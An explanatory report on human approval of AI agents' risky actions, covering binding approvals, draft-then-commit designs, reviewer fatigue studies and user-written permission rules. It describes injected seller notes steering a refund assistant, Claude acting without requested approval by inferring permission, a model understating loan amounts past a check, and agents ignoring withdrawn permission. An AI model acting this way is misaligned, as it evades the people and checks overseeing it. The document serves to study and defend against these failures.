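A person may have to judge whether a customer's reason for cancelling a flight is true. Many businesses also have a person confirm an agent's riskiest actions. The person's decision helps only if it covers exactly what the agent then does, and if the person pays attention and has no reason to cheat.

### Approval, permission and a "yes" in the chat

An approval allows one particular action, while a standing permission allows a class of actions in advance, such as every refund up to $200. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, contrasts permission to make bank transfers with permission to transfer $100 to Bob.

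A customer's "yes" in a conversation is a weak form of approval because it is only text that the model has to interpret. Suppose a seller's note misleads a refund assistant into asking whether it should refund a kettle and update the customer's email address. The customer, thinking about the kettle, types "yes please", and the assistant may treat this as approval of both actions. The shop can avoid this problem by giving each action its own button, which sends the customer's decision directly to the shop's software without going through the model.

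Commercial products sometimes infer a person's approval instead of asking for it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but users could rule out such inferences only by blocking the tool or disconnecting it.

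### What an approval has to cover

Suppose a customer wants the full $290 back on a scratched coffee machine, order 1077. A manager approves a partial refund of $250 to the card that paid for it. If the stored approval says only "refund approved", several things can go wrong:

| Detail missing from the approval | What the assistant could then do |
|---|---|
| Operation | Issue $250 in store credit as well |
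| Target | Refund a different order |
| Amount | Refund $290, which is still within the $300 monthly limit |
| Recipient | Pay a card number that came from a seller's note |
| Time and number of uses | Use the same approval again next month |

To prevent this, the shop's software can calculate a digest of the details, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. It stores the digest with the manager's identity, an expiry time and a single-use number. A UT Austin lecture calls such an approval "a capability with a narrow lifetime".

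Several of the patched security flaws that Santos-Grueiro examined were of this kind. In the coding tool Cursor, a user could approve a command without seeing all its arguments. In the agent product OpenClaw, an approved file transfer could take place on a different machine.

Two popular agent frameworks also leave gaps in how they handle approval. LangChain matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks that the approval is still valid when the tool runs. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, ties each decision to one call and a fingerprint of its arguments.

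Checking each detail separately isn't enough either. Suppose one manager approves the refund, and then someone corrects the order record to say that the customer scratched the machine. Another manager approves a refund on the corrected record but later withdraws that approval. A careless check could test separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval was based on the current record. The refund would pass because the first approval meets one condition and the second meets the other, although neither meets both. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval.

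### Draft, then commit

Draft-then-commit divides a sensitive action into two tool calls, so that the agent can prepare the action without being able to complete it on its own authority:

1. The assistant calls `draft_refund(1077, $250)`. The tool saves a draft and moves no money.
2. The shop's software adds the customer's account number from the login session, and the price, the original card and any earlier refunds from its records. It then calculates the digest.
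3. The manager reviews these details on a page produced by the shop's software and approves the draft. The software stores the approval.
4. The assistant calls `commit_refund` with only the draft's number.
5. The commit code reads the draft and the approval from the database. It confirms that they match, that the approval is unused and unexpired, and that the refund still satisfies the shop's rules. It marks the approval as used and reserves the money in the same transaction.

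The assistant can't change the amount in the last call because the call doesn't include one. If the customer wants a different amount, the assistant has to create a new draft, which needs a new approval.

SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) recommends this design for email changes and payments, and stresses that the commit tool should check the session state, not the model's reasoning. If the model can write `manager_approved = true` into that state, however, the commit step is checking the model's own claim, so the article goes too far in saying that the session state can't be wrong. The article also makes human approval optional. Without that approval, a hijacked agent could create a draft and then commit it, unless other records show what the customer asked for.

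A loan test in *Janus* (2026), a system that keeps signed records of agents' actions, shows the danger of relying on a model's account of a request. The model declared each loan request's details, a simulated reviewer approved everything, and ordinary code compared the declared amount with the agent's limit. Across two sets of runs, the code refused all 41 loans that the model had declared to be over the limit. But it paid seven loans whose amounts the model had understated, even though the comparison was correct and the signed records were intact. A commit step should take the amount from the original application.

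The commit step also has to confirm that permission still exists. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that the account's owner could withdraw to three τ-bench retail tasks. When the owner withdrew it just before the agent's first change and nothing checked the permission again, four of the five models made the unauthorised change in every run. The benchmark's scorer, which checks only the final database, gave those runs full marks. With a check at the moment of the change, no unauthorised change went through.

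### How carefully people decide

The main argument for asking a person is that they may know something that no rule covers. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other system of that name, gives the example of an email asking an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. The study tested six ways of involving users in permission decisions, across three scenarios and with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, but no design was best in every setting, and fatigue affected the results. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often real people make good decisions.

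According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this high rate doesn't show that users approve without reading.

Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had a reason to favor the classifier. The classifier would probably do worse against business-logic abuse.

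Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be true, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice an attack.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because routine prompts use up the attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones. The figures from Anthropic's test show how this could happen. Suppose one system asks about every action, and its tired reviewer blocks 5% of dangerous commands. Another asks less often and shows its reviewer only half of the dangerous commands, but that reviewer is fresh and blocks 17% of those. The second system stops 8.5% of all dangerous commands (0.5 × 17%), and it would beat the first as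 long as it showed more than 5/17, or about 29%, of them. Both systems still block far too few for a shop to rely on.

Fatigue also leads people to switch prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

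#### Better prompts

More informative approval prompts can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

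Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
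| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. At work, a much smaller share of the requests reviewers see would be unsafe, and they might be less alert.

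Hossain and colleagues also used the software that traces each file's history as an automatic gate, which reduced the share of unsafe actions one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. This was a separate experiment, but it suggests that such evidence may be more useful when used in a fixed check than when shown to a reviewer.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also make decisions in advance, before they get tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

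One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
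| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between them and people who reviewed actions referred by the model was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time overall.

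Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. When asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action.

Part of this gap could arise because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and received no prompt, but that can't explain all of it. For the lounge pass, 19 of the 35 people with their own rules (54%) approved the purchase when asked, compared with 32% of the group that was asked to approve every action.

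These results don't show how much harm the rules would allow. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. If someone understands an extra action and agrees to it, their approval extends what the agent is authorised to do. The money and messages were imaginary, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group that wrote rules, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised.

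### Asking less often

A system can avoid many approval prompts by automatically establishing that an action is safe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it turns one approval into a standing permission for that type of action.

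*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on Fides and uses planning to reduce the number of approval requests. In Fides, the model plans without knowing the rules. Prudentia tells the model which tools are restricted and whether its context contains untrusted text. The model can then look for a plan that needs no approval, such as leaving a courier's email hidden and paying the account already on file.

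An agent that has to read untrusted text can ask the user to endorse the text as trustworthy. For example, if an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. This saves effort but makes each mistake more serious. If an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user misses it, the agent can carry out that task too.

Kolluri and colleagues counted human interventions on tasks that the agent completed. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 interventions across the benchmark and completed 73.2% of tasks, while Fides needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. With o3-mini and no interventions allowed, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, Fides 50.1%, and an agent that needs approval for every consequential action 24.3%. The researchers assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and stop attacks, and did not test how well people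 make these decisions.

Users have more reason to read approval requests when they rarely see them. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell for agents that tracks the flow of data, and tests it under attack. In 39 of the 45 runs where the attacker's text reached the model, the first approval request was for the attack itself. On average, the user received 1.2 requests by the time a refusal stopped the attack, compared with 4.1 in a loosely configured sandbox.

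Software could also predict what a user would choose, but the user would not have approved the action. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people become much less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake, so their earlier choices may not predict their later ones well.

### When the customer may be the attacker

Prudentia treats the user as trusted, as do most of these systems. Michael and Roesner found that only one of the 21 proposals they reviewed addressed malicious users. They warn that a customer-service agent must not let a user's intentions determine that user's permissions, and cite the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant.

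If the refund assistant asks a stranger to confirm a refund on order 1042, the stranger will say yes. The customer's confirmation still helps against a third party, since an honest customer would reject an email change that came from a seller's note. If someone may have taken over the account, the shop should send the confirmation request to the email address already on file, not to the new one.

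An exception to the shop's rules needs approval from someone who works for the shop and doesn't benefit from the refund. That person can still be deceived, particularly by a summary the model wrote from the customer's story. The approval page should therefore show the order record, earlier refunds and the exact payment, and label the customer's claims as claims.

Reviewers also need time and a reason to be careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing people with the necessary expertise, rewarding them for doing the job well and rotating them between tasks to limit fatigue. If one in a hundred of the shop's million requests needed a manager's approval, and each decision took 33 seconds, the reviews would take about 92 hours. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a reason to rush them.

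The shop can limit the damage from a careless approval by deciding in advance which rules a manager may waive. A manager could approve a refund above $200, or a refund for a crushed parcel a day after the deadline. The commit code should block a payment to a stranger for order 1042 even if the manager clicks "approve".
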